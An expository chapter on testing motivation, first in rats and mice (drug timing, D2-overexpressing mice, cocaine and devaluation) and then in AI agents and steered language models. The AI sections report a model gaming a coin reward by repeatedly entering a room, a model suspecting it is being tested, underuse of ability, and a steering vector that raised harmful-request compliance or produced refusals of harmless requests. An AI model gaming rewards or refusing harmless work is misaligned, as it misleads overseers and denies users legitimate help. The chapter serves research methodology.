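One reason to run the transfer and devaluation tests in the same animals is that separate groups cannot show whether two changes occur in the same animal. If a drug wears off quickly, each animal can also serve as its own control. Bailey, Chun and colleagues gave every mouse a drug-free solution and two doses of haloperidol in a randomized order, and tested each dose twice at each work requirement, so practice was unlikely to favor one dose.

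Control animals should go through everything except the change under study. For a brain lesion, that means surgery without the damage. For a drug that acts on an artificial receptor, it means giving the same drug to animals that lack the receptor, as Halbout and colleagues did.

The timing of a treatment limits which processes it could have affected. A drug given only before the test cannot have affected the original learning, and one that has worn off by the test cannot impair movement during it. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave rats flupenthixol just before the rats had a chance to learn that a food had become more valuable. In a later test without the drug, the rats increased their reward seeking as usual, so they had learned the new value while their dopamine receptors were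 blocked. If the experimenters had given flupenthixol before the test instead, weak responding could have reflected either poor learning or poor performance.

Moving from a drugged state to an undrugged one can itself disrupt behavior. The fullest design has four groups. One receives the drug only in training, one only at the test, one both times and one not at all.

People inject the animals, score videos and decide which animals to exclude, so their expectations can bias the results even when a computer counts the lever presses. To prevent this, a colleague can label the syringes or cages with codes and keep the key until the analysis is finished. Before the experiment starts, the researchers should write down which row of the table they expect the results to match, which score and which minutes of each test they will analyze, and how large a change they will count as an effect.

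### Mice with extra D2 receptors

People with schizophrenia tend to have more dopamine D2 receptors in the striatum, and many also lack motivation. To study the connection, researchers bred mice with an added gene that produces extra D2 receptors in the striatum. In *Transient Overexpression of Striatal D2 Receptors Impairs Operant Motivation and Interval Timing*, Drew, Simpson and colleagues tested 10 of these mice and another 10 whose food contained doxycycline, an antibiotic that switches the added gene off. Nine of the 19 control mice also ate doxycycline and did not differ from the other ten on any measure, so the antibiotic itself probably had little effect.

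All the mice worked for evaporated milk on a progressive ratio that started at two presses and doubled after every reward. A session ended after two hours or after three minutes without a press.

| Compared with controls | Extra D2 receptors | Added gene switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the mouse quit | Shorter | Similar |
| Rewards earned | Fewer | Similar |
| Total presses | Fewer | Fewer |
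| Visits to the food tray while milk was available | Similar | Similar |

Switching off the gene therefore restored most, but not all, of the mice's willingness to work. The number of rewards is a coarse measure on this schedule. A mouse that has earned six rewards needs 128 presses for the seventh, and it gets the same score whether it quits after 2 presses or 120. Counting total presses can distinguish these cases.

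The mice with extra receptors were also poor at judging a 24-second interval, and a distorted sense of time could lower the breakpoint. But imprecise timing alone is unlikely to explain why they quit early, because mice with the gene switched off worked about as long as controls even though their timing had not fully recovered.

To check whether the mice still enjoyed sweet tastes, the experimenters offered six new mice with extra receptors and six controls a choice between water and 10% sucrose. Both groups strongly preferred the sucrose, whether or not they were hungry. This is weak evidence that "liking" was normal, because a mouse that enjoyed sugar half as much might still choose it over water. More graded measures can detect such a difference. In *A role for reward valuation in the serotonergic modulation of impulsivity*, mice that lacked one type of serotonin receptor drank more evaporated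 milk than controls and licked more for sucrose. In *Dissociation of Hedonic Reaction to Reward and Incentive Motivation*, Ward, Simpson and colleagues (2012) later returned to the D2 mice to separate their immediate reaction to a reward from their motivation to get it.

The motor evidence came from earlier experiments, in which the D2 mice moved normally in an open arena and swam at normal speed. Those results rule out general weakness, but they are weaker evidence about whether pressing a lever hundreds of times was harder for these mice. Measuring the time per press would have tested that more directly.

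Drew and colleagues concluded that the mice had a deficit in "wanting". The results fit that conclusion better than a loss of "liking" or a gross motor problem. But the study had no devaluation or transfer test, so it cannot rule out a problem with what the mice knew about the lever. The mice had taken a median of two sessions to learn to press reliably, while controls took one.

Later papers explain the deficit differently. Simpson, Waltz and colleagues (2012), in *Schizophrenia in Translation*, compared the mice to people with schizophrenia, who seem to enjoy rewards normally but have trouble representing how rewarding an action will be. On that view, the mice undervalue the reward that pressing will bring. Filla, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *Striatal dopamine D2 receptors regulate effort but not value-based decision making*, compared decisions about effort with decisions about value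 and found that the deficit was specific to effort. In normal mice, dopamine levels in the ventral striatum were lower when a reward required more work, but the D2 mice did not show this relationship. The 2018 finding is better evidence on this point because it came from comparing the two kinds of decisions.

The location of the extra receptors also matters. *Accumbens dopamine D2 receptors increase motivation by decreasing inhibitory transmission* reports that adding D2 receptors to one group of cells in the nucleus accumbens made mice work more on a progressive ratio. *Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia and Dopaminergic Transmission*, a review, attributes such opposite results to whether the extra receptors appear in adulthood or during development. But development cannot fully explain them, because switching off the gene in adult mice restored most of their persistence. It is therefore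 too broad to conclude that extra D2 receptors reduce motivation.

### Rats after repeated cocaine

In *Repeated cocaine exposure facilitates the expression of incentive motivation*, LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund (2013) gave the same rats a transfer test and a devaluation test. The rats worked for food pellets throughout, so cocaine's own value as a reward could not explain any change.

| Days | What happened |
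|---|---|
| 1–14 | Rats pressed one lever for grain pellets; a second lever did nothing |
| 15–28 | A 30-second sound ended with three grain pellets |
| 29–34 | 11 rats received cocaine daily and 13 received saline |
| 35–44 | Rest in the home cage |
| 45–48 | More practice on the first lever, then pressing without food |
| 49 | Transfer test |
| 50–53 | Rats pressed the second lever for a new kind of pellet |
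| 54 and 56 | Devaluation tests, with a day of practice between them |

In the transfer test, the food sound increased pressing in the cocaine group but not reliably in the saline group. LeBlanc and colleagues chose conditions in which normal rats show little transfer, to leave room for an increase. Both groups went to the food tray more during the sound, so the saline rats had learned that it signaled food. The rats had learned about the sound and the lever before they received cocaine, so the change was in how they used that learning.

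The result depends partly on using the elevation ratio as the score. Before the sounds, the cocaine rats pressed 3.1 times a minute and the saline rats 5.2. That difference was not statistically reliable, but it could still inflate the cocaine rats' ratio. If the sound had added two presses a minute in both groups, the cocaine rats would have scored 0.62 and the saline rats 0.58.

Another possible explanation is that cocaine weakened the rats' restraint instead of making the sound more attractive. Marshall and colleagues later found that a 30-second cue ending in three pellets can suppress pressing, because rats hold back when they expect a valuable reward. The similar number of tray visits is weak evidence against this explanation.

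Before each devaluation test, the rats spent an hour eating either the new pellets they had earned or a third kind they had received free. They then had five minutes with the lever, which delivered no food. Saline rats pressed less after eating the earned pellets, while cocaine rats pressed about equally in both tests. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.05). Both groups pressed less in the second test than in the first, which shows that one extinction test can affect the next. The experimenters had controlled for this by having half the rats in each group take the tests in the opposite order.

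Pressing then earned the new pellets again. If cocaine had simply produced a habit, the cocaine rats should have pressed less once they tasted the unwanted pellets. The saline rats did press less, but the cocaine rats did not reliably do so. The groups did not differ significantly, so the cocaine rats may have been compulsive, less affected by the meal, or no different from the saline rats.

Two choices in the analysis favored the conclusion. The experimenters excluded a saline rat that pressed unusually often for the devalued food, which is how a rat with a habit would behave. After looking at the data, they also decided to analyze the first 10 minutes of the 25-minute rewarded phase. Both choices had reasonable justifications, but fixing the rules beforehand would have been better.

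A separate experiment with 24 rats confirmed that the cocaine treatment made rats increasingly active from the first day to the sixth. But general restlessness probably does not explain the main results, because the cocaine rats did not press more than the others when no sound was playing.

The study is reasonable evidence that the same rats can become more responsive to food cues and less responsive to a food's current value, but these may not be separate changes. The rats had spent 45 minutes in the test chambers after each cocaine injection, so the chamber could have become a cue that kept them pressing for food they no longer wanted. Testing devaluation in a chamber that the rats had never visited on cocaine would help show whether the changes are separate.

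### Diagnosing the rat that pressed half as much

The drug in the opening example reduced a rat's presses from 900 to 450. Suppose the experimenter runs the full set of tests on groups of similar rats and gets these average results.

| Test | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Time per press | 1 second | 1 second |
| Pause between runs of presses | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Breakpoint | 77 | 50 |
| Chow eaten when the lever is also available | 1.5 grams | 5 grams |
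| Preference when both foods are free | Pellets | Pellets |
| Presses for valued and devalued food | 30 and 10 | 15 and 5 |
| Presses per minute before and during a cue for a third food | 4 and 7 | 2 and 2.2 |
| Presses on the lever that matches a cue | 70% | 70% |
| Positive reactions to sucrose | 12 | 12 |
| Aversive reactions to quinine | 10 | 10 |

The drugged rats press at the normal speed once they start, so motor slowing is unlikely. They eat more chow, so they have not lost their appetite, and their reactions to sucrose suggest that they enjoy it as much as before. The devaluation index is 0.5 with or without the drug, so the rats still know which lever earns which food and still act on what each food is worth. This result counts against both habit and lost knowledge.

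The remaining explanation is a loss of cue-driven "wanting". The cue for a third food raises the elevation ratio to 0.64 in undrugged rats but only to 0.52 in drugged ones, although cues still guide the drugged rats to the matching lever. But this cannot be the whole diagnosis, because the drugged rats also press half as much as undrugged rats when no cue is playing. Either the lever and the chamber normally act as cues too, or the drug makes the rats less willing to work for some other reason.

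The best diagnosis is a loss of the activational side of motivation, because the rats still seek food and choose sensibly between foods but are slower to start working and quit sooner. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern after a loss of dopamine. This resemblance is a reason to test whether the drug acts on dopamine, but it is not evidence that it does, since drugs that don't act on dopamine might have the same effects.

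The results do not show whether the drugged rats find the work more effortful or its reward less attractive. The free-food test could have missed a small drop in the value of pellets. The next step would be to offer the same reward for two kinds of work, and then different rewards for the same kind of work, as Bailey and Chun's group did. A subtle motor problem is also possible, since a stiffer lever can lengthen the pauses without slowing the presses.

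### When tests of the same motivation disagree

Two tests of "motivation" can give different results because they require different things of the animal. In *Reducing ventral tegmental dopamine D2 receptor expression* (2015), rats with fewer D2 receptors in the midbrain worked much harder than controls for sucrose and cocaine on a progressive ratio. They did not differ from controls on a fixed ratio, in extinction, or in a test of whether they would resume seeking a reward after stopping. The researchers concluded that the rats had more incentive motivation, but it fits all the results better to say that the rats tolerated a rising work requirement for a reward they were still receiving.

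The reverse pattern appears in *Schizophrenia-associated 22q11.2 deletion elevates striatal acetylcholine and disrupts thalamostriatal projections*, a study of mice with that deletion. The mice pressed less than their normal siblings on two progressive ratios but at a normal rate on a random ratio, a form of variable ratio. They also behaved normally when they could press once for sweetened milk or eat free chow. One press is so little work that this choice test could hardly have detected a reluctance to work, so its result does not contradict the low breakpoints. The random-ratio result is more informative because it shows that the mice could learn the task and press at a normal rate.

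Chance can also make the tests disagree. If a treatment affects six measures and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting its effect, all six will detect it only about 26% of the time, assuming the experiments are independent. One null result among several positive ones is therefore not a good reason to divide motivation into two kinds. The researchers should compare the sizes of the effects and their margins of error, then use more animals to repeat the test that disagrees.

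If the disagreement persists, the experimenter can make the tests more alike one feature at a time. For the mice with the deletion, the experimenter could raise the average requirement on the random ratio to the level at which the mice quit the progressive ratio. If they then pressed less than their siblings, the amount of work would explain the difference. If they still pressed normally, the steadily rising requirement would be a more likely cause, and a low breakpoint would be poor evidence that the mice want food less.

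## Give cost, choice and devaluation tests to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as a language model that searches files and runs programs. An agent that stops before finishing a task may lack the ability, give the goal little weight, or be repeating an earlier pattern of actions. Similar explanations apply to a rat that stops pressing a lever, and several research groups have adapted animal tests to distinguish between these explanations in AI agents. Most of the language models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are out of date, but the methods and their flaws are still instructive.

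### Find out what the agent can do

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a motor check is a capability control, which tests whether the agent can do a task, separately from whether it chooses to. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) built such a control. They tested language models on parts of a task, used the results to predict how well the models should do on the whole task, and measured how far they fell short of that prediction.

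In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimeters tall. The model could measure each one as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging several readings reduces the error, with diminishing returns. For an 8-centimeter block, the standard error is 0.8 centimeters after one reading, 0.4 after four and 0.2 after 16.

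In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added a randomly drawn error to every block's true height, picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest, and recorded how tall those two really were. The average is the height that the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it did in the separate test. The score is

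score = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

where "random" is the average height from picking two blocks at random, about 15 centimeters. If a model's predicted height is 17 centimeters and its towers average 16, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1, provided it does as well as its poor measuring allows. Everitt and colleagues call this score goal-directedness, but it reflects how fully a model uses its abilities for an assigned goal. It does not show whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome, as a devaluation test would.

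They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, took one reading of each block and wrote that it should probably take more, but didn't. The length of the conversation did not explain the decline. Adding encouragement to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers but did not close the gap.

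The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. A model that held back on both would seem to be doing its best. A low score could also mean that the model did not understand how the parts fit together, though this seemed rare in the logs. The model could also have a competing goal. Developers may train models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements, much as a need to save energy might discourage a rat from pressing a lever.

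Everitt and colleagues also counted how many readings a model took when estimating height was its only task. This resembles a progressive ratio, since each extra reading improves the estimate less than the one before. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could reflect either that or careful persistence.

### Put a price on what the agent seems to value

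A capability control does not show how much an agent would give up to reach a goal. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) drew on progressive ratios to measure this in three reinforcement-learning agents, increasing what the agents had to give up to help a partner.

Each of the three was a "tall" agent that shared a simple grid world with a "short" one. The tall agent could pick and eat any fruit. The short agent could eat only yellow fruit, could not reach the trees, and often failed to grasp fruit even on shrubs. The tall agent could help by picking a yellow fruit that its partner had failed to grasp and dropping it for the partner to eat. The researchers put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red so that helping would mean losing food. The tall agent found nothing to eat while crossing the desert, so it lost more food when the desert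 was wider.

The researchers gave the three tall agents different amounts of concern for their partner by changing their reward during training:

reward = own food − β × (own recent food − partner's recent food)

The subtraction applied only when the tall agent was ahead. If its recent total is 10 and its partner's is 2, Agent A, with a β of 0.75, loses 6 from its reward, while Agent C, with a β of 0.25, loses 2. In the test, Agent A helped more than Agent B (β = 0.5) as the desert widened, and Agent C stopped helping.

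The researchers had set the agents' motives, so they knew which order to expect, and the test results matched it. Animal researchers can rarely check a test of motivation this way. But there was only one agent at each value of β, so chance differences in training could have contributed to the order.

Mao and colleagues also did not test a neutral action as a control. By their own criteria, a morally motivated agent should tolerate rising costs for helping but not for a neutral action, so they drew no conclusion about the agents' moral motives. Agent A might have crossed a wide desert whatever was on the other side. The researchers thought their agents would probably behave the same if the short agent were gone. If so, the tall agent might go on picking and dropping yellow fruit with no one to help, which would look more like habit than concern.

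In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) charged language models for access to a preferred topic. They first asked each of three Claude models 300 times what it would like to talk about, and wrote letters on the themes that came up most. Each model could then explore four rooms with 20 letters each. One room had the model's preferred topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model.

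Each model completed ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, movement was free. In the second, the model received 200 coins after reading four letters and then had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for the preferred topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, the model instead earned coins for entering rooms, 2 for the preferred room and 20 for the one with criticism. The table gives the average share of letters that came from the preferred room. An even split between rooms would be 25%.

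| Model | No coins | Preferred room costs most | Preferred room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Tagliabue and Dung argue that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still showed a strong preference, because a tenfold price difference should otherwise have driven them almost completely away from the expensive room. This argument holds only if the coins mattered to the models. The coins bought nothing except entry, and the models typically had plenty left. Sonnet 3.7 finished with an average of 173 of its 200, and Sonnet 4 with 130. The shares also include the first four letters, which the models read before any price applied.

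The result also depends on the measure. When Opus 4 had to pay, the preferred room's share of its reading fell, but the model read more letters overall, so the average number it read in that room rose from 4.6 to 6.0. A demand curve would not show a drop, because it plots the amount consumed rather than the share.

Another problem is that the coins depended on entering a room, not on reading. In the reward condition, Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, largely by repeatedly entering and leaving the room that contained criticism. Tagliabue and Dung reply that if the models were only collecting coins, they should all have behaved the same way, whereas Opus 4 sometimes stopped and described a conflict with its values. But the models could also have differed in how well they understood the rules. Sonnet 4 often failed to realize that it could stay in a room and keep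 reading after paying once.

A better version would charge for each letter and give the coins another use. It would also include a condition with the same price in every room, to separate the effect of the price difference from the effect of introducing coins.

### Costs and rewards that exist only in words

The desert in Mao's experiment reduced how much the tall agent could eat. In many language-model experiments, the prompt only describes a penalty. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and offered them that many points. In one version, the prompt said choosing 3 would also cause momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. In another, it said choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Other versions described the intensity in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating"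 for pleasure. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times.

When the game involved no pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time, so they could follow the game. On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was low and mostly avoided 3 when the pain was above some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. A threshold is more informative than constant avoidance because it shows that the model's choice depended on the size of the penalty and not just on the word "pain".

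The threshold is still hard to interpret. The prompt told the models that their goal was to maximize points, so they could have chosen 3 because they were following instructions. Avoiding pain could come from safety training, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play on the grounds that the game encouraged self-harm. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals together with choices of 1 or 2, although refusing to play doesn't show a trade-off between points and pain.

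Some models also seem to have misread the verbal scales. Claude 3 Opus refused all 50 times when the prompt offered "extremely intense" pleasure but only 17 times when it offered "exhilarating" pleasure, which the researchers meant to be stronger. Before interpreting such a test, experimenters should ask the model to rank the descriptions, just as they would check that rats can tell two foods apart.

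These models are now obsolete, and the researchers did not treat their results as proof of feeling. A model could use what it has learned about how people respond to pain without being averse to pain.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, compared what models report about their motivation with what they do. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they carried out the tasks or chose between two of them. A language model then graded the finished work for effort and quality.

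The ratings were stable and partly predicted behavior. When a model chose the same task from a pair twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. Ratings correlated with graded effort at 0.31, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation in effort, and with answer length at only 0.18.

These relationships may reflect ability as well as motivation. The tasks included counting to a billion, which is tedious but also impossible in practice. When models explained their low ratings, they used words such as "tedious" but also "illegal" and "capable", so some ratings were probably judgments about what the model could or should do. Comparing only tasks that a model does equally well when required to do them would help separate ability from motivation. The model also never had to do the task it chose. The prompt told it to, but the experimenters stopped the output as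 soon as it had chosen.

Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence before each task to change the model's motivation. A promise of $1,000 made models choose a task more often. Calling the task futile made them avoid it, and calling it futile or meaningless consistently reduced effort and quality. But the futility message included the words "no point in trying hard", which a model might treat as an instruction. Encouraging messages raised reported motivation in every case but had mixed effects on the work. Reported motivation can therefore rise without a matching change in effort, so researchers need to measure both.

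### Make an outcome useless

A devaluation test makes an outcome not worth getting, rather than harder to get as a cost test does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a devaluation test on an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The agent had to reach a goal square in a grid in as few steps as possible. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent always collected the key it needed. Other grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still collected it in 17 of 100 runs.

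This looks like a habit, but there are other explanations. The prompt still explained what keys do and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door. An agent that followed this advice too literally would collect the key without any habit. The researchers also had no matched grid without the key, so in some of the 17% of runs the agent may have wandered onto that square by accident. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest route to the goal, 75% went toward the key, which makes it less likely that all of these runs were accidents. But there were few such moves, about 3% of the total.

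A different grid did have a matched control, the same grid without the key. It had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, and the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the agent took the same route when there was no key, which would be the most useful comparison for showing that the key attracted it. Collecting the key also required no extra steps, so the result is little evidence of whether the agent would take a longer route to get it.

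The key did not start out valuable to the agent and then become useless in either test. The researchers suggest that the agent may have associated keys with progress because of games described in its training data. A full test would let the agent use keys to open doors in several grids, then remove the doors and the explanation of keys, and compare it with an agent that had never needed a key.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, took away the reason for a behavior partway through the test. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with the long-term goal of reducing emissions. The prompt told them to pursue profit until the fund reached a target size, then sell their high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones. Once the fund reached that size, buying stocks for profit no longer served any purpose.

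The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more likely they were to continue. GPT-4o mini continued to a substantial degree after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched its purchases correctly even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all of its old stocks. Long training has a similar effect in rats, but the agents' earlier trades remained in the conversation as examples they could copy, and the agents were not learning a habit through changes to their weights.

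To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents mostly stayed closer to their long-term goal, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. In another version, they replaced only the agents' own earlier responses with random text, and the agents did worse afterward when there was more of it. This suggests the agents were copying patterns, but an agent that copies gibberish cannot trade at all, so the result is not evidence of attachment to the old goal. Most of the correlations between this copying and the original failures were also not statistically significant.

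The agents could have failed simply because they didn't notice that they had reached the target, since they had to check the fund's value themselves. An agent that missed this would keep pursuing profit, like a rat that has not yet learned that its food has lost its value.

### Build in what the animal already has

Animals have needs and limits that an AI agent may lack, so the experimenter has to add them or find a substitute for these tests.

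| Animal test | What the test relies on | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive ratio | Hunger, fatigue and other things to do | A limited supply of actions that it could spend on something else |
| Effort-based choice | Two foods the animal will eat | Two outcomes it picks without instruction, at prices that reduce what it can do later |
| Devaluation by satiety | A stomach that fills up | A task that needs only a certain amount of each outcome |
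| Extinction test | No food to reveal its current value | Replies that do not reveal what an action achieved |
| Pavlovian-instrumental transfer | Separate training with the cue and the response | A cue and an action that it has never met together |
| Taste reactivity | Reactions that require no choice | No obvious counterpart |

An agent that doesn't tire and has no competing use for its time has little reason to stop working, so its breakpoint may only reflect when the experimenter ends the session. One solution is to give it 60 actions to divide between two kinds of document. A document on topic A might require 1, 2, 4 or 8 actions, while one on topic B always requires 1. Each requirement should be tested in a fresh conversation, because an agent's performance can decline as a conversation gets longer, and that decline could look like a response to the requirement. The experimenter should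 then raise the requirement for topic B instead, to see whether the agent tolerates extra actions for topic A in particular or ignores the number of actions in general.

The prompt should explain the prices without telling the agent which topic to prefer. If the prompt assigns a goal, as in the block-building tasks, the test measures how well the agent pursues that goal rather than what it would choose for itself.

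In a devaluation test, an agent might write a report using two databases, one with weather records and one with sales records. After using both several times, it gets a message that the report no longer needs weather data. The message should not mention the databases, so that to change its behavior, the agent has to combine the news with what it knows about where each kind of record comes from. Other runs should make sales data unnecessary instead, to control for a preference for one database.

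The test needs a substitute for extinction, because freezing a language model's weights doesn't stop it from learning from what it reads during the conversation. If a search returned weather records, the agent might stop searching because the records were useless, even if it had ignored the message. The experimenter can instead answer every search with "request received". After a few such replies, the agent may infer that the databases are broken, so its earliest choices are the most informative.

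With an AI agent, the experimenter can avoid this problem by copying the conversation 100 times just before the test and recording only the first search in each copy. If 50 of the 100 copies still search for weather records, the agent may be repeating its earlier searches, or it may have missed the message or forgotten which database is which. The experimenter can check the last two possibilities by asking other copies what the report needs and where to find it. The experimenter can also run the test after 5 earlier searches and again after 50, to see whether a longer history makes the agent less sensitive to the change.

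Running one conversation 100 times is more like testing one rat 100 times than like testing 100 rats. The runs can give a precise estimate of what the agent does after that prompt, but the result may depend on a detail of the wording. The experimenter therefore needs many versions of the task, with different topics, names and orders, and should treat each version as the unit of analysis.

An agent may also recognize that it is in an experiment. In pilot sessions for the four-room study, Opus 4 often suggested that harsh letters were a test of its reasoning or ethics. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that direct challenges to its values prompted this. The model made no such comments during the main sessions, but that is only weak evidence that it no longer suspected a test.

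## Check whether an edit changed an AI agent's goal

An experimenter can keep an unedited copy of an AI agent and give it exactly the same tests as the edited one, whereas a neuroscientist who damages a rat's brain cannot get the original rat back for comparison. This makes it easy to show that a goal edit changed what the agent does, but harder to show why, because the edit might have given the agent a new goal, damaged an ability or blocked one particular action.

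### How researchers edit a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something from those activations, such as which of two tasks the model will choose. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the activations while the model runs. If h is the original activation, v is the vector and m is the strength of the edit, then

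edited h = h + mv

Ablation instead removes whatever part of the activation lies along v. If v has a length of 1, then

edited h = h − (h · v)v

Suppose h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0). Steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering tests whether pushing the activations along v is enough to change behavior, while ablation tests whether the model's normal behavior depends on v.

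Researchers can also edit the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that this also amounts to adding something to the activations, although the amount added depends on the input. The same tests therefore suit both kinds of edit.

### Redirecting a network in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a neural network that moves through mazes toward a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

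About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, that roughly match the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels had high values where the cheese was. The researchers tested the role of these eleven by replacing their values with those from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in 11% if it was in the same place.

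The researchers then raised one of the 32,768 values at that point in the network, in a single channel, and the network often headed for the matching part of the maze. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led directly to the target. The average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all eleven. These scores reflect the probability of each move, not the chance of reaching the target. If each of four moves had a probability of 0.695, the network would make all four only about 23% of the time.

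Placing the cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese. The researchers also removed the cheese from the maze when they scored the edits, so the real cheese could not counteract them.

The edited network could still navigate, which is evidence against general damage. But the edit may have changed the network's representation of the cheese's location without changing its goal. Similarly, a rat misled about where food is may go to the wrong arm of a maze, but it still wants the food.

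### Steering a language model's choices

Gilg and colleagues derived a preference vector from a model's own choices and used it to move how often the model chose a task from about 1% to 99%. They had Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then fitted a probe to predict the scores. Its predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the scores of tasks left out of the fitting. To steer a choice, they added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words.

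After ablation of the vector, the model made the same choice as before on 98–99% of pairs. Ablating random directions disrupted its choices more, leaving about 75–96% unchanged. The model therefore does not need the vector to choose, even though the vector can control a choice. Similarly, electrical stimulation can make a rat eat, but this alone does not show what makes a hungry rat eat. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the information across many directions, so removing one makes little difference.

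In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even more accurately, but steering shifted choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The estimate is imprecise because the test used just ten pairs of tasks, though much stronger steering did not help. A direction that predicts a model's preferences may therefore not change them when used for steering.

An experimenter who looked only at task choices would have missed two other effects of the vector. In Gemma, adding it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests because of invented safety concerns.

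A probe fitted before an edit may stop working afterward, so the goal may have changed even if the old probe shows no change. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to prefer cruel tasks, and the original probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the model's new preferences. A probe fitted to the edited model reached 0.71.

A probe may also pick up wording instead of a motive. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) used the game in which Keeling and colleagues offered models points along with described pain or pleasure. Steering along a direction that separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts changed how strongly Gemma-2-9B favored one answer over another. A probe told the two kinds of prompt apart perfectly from the first layers, but a simple count of the words also did well, since one set of prompts contained "pain" and the other "pleasure".

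### Score preference and competence separately

A strong edit can make a model favor the intended answer and also make it worse at answering. Xu and colleagues measure the two effects separately. For a prompt such as a request for a restaurant review, they take one favorable answer and one unfavorable answer and find the model's probability of giving each. In simplified form, if the edit is meant to produce favorable reviews, the scores are

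preference = favorable / (favorable + unfavorable)

competence = favorable + unfavorable

The table gives an invented example. Real probabilities for whole reviews would be far smaller.

| | Favorable review | Unfavorable review | Anything else | Preference | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| Moderate edit | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| Strong edit | 9% | 1% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

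The strong edit gives a higher preference score than the moderate edit, but the model writes a favorable review less often. Xu and colleagues found this trade-off in two fairly small models, both for steering vectors and for weight changes. As the edits got stronger, preference rose and then leveled off, while competence was highest with little or no editing.

The competence score also has a weakness, because it counts a good review that differs from both examples as "anything else". A capability control is more convincing for an agent because it tests whether the agent can complete a task in any acceptable way.

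### Correcting an action without repairing its cause

An edit can fix many errors and still leave the agent no better at deciding what to do. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) edited models that had to choose whether to use a tool, ask the user for information, answer directly or decline. A detector applied each edit only when the model seemed likely to be making a particular kind of error. For one model, Phi-3.5-mini, the edit produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions.

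| Decisions that the edit touched | Correct afterward | Wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that had been wrong | 107 | 93 |
| 93 that had been correct | 41 | 52 |

Of the 93 decisions that were still wrong, 46 had changed from one error to another. Li and Li give the example of an agent that asks the user a question instead of searching for flights. The question helps if the user forgot to name a departure city. It is a new error if no tool can meet the request, and it replaces a correct decision with a wrong one if the user has already given every detail. The edit made the agent ask more often but did not make it better at recognizing when to ask.

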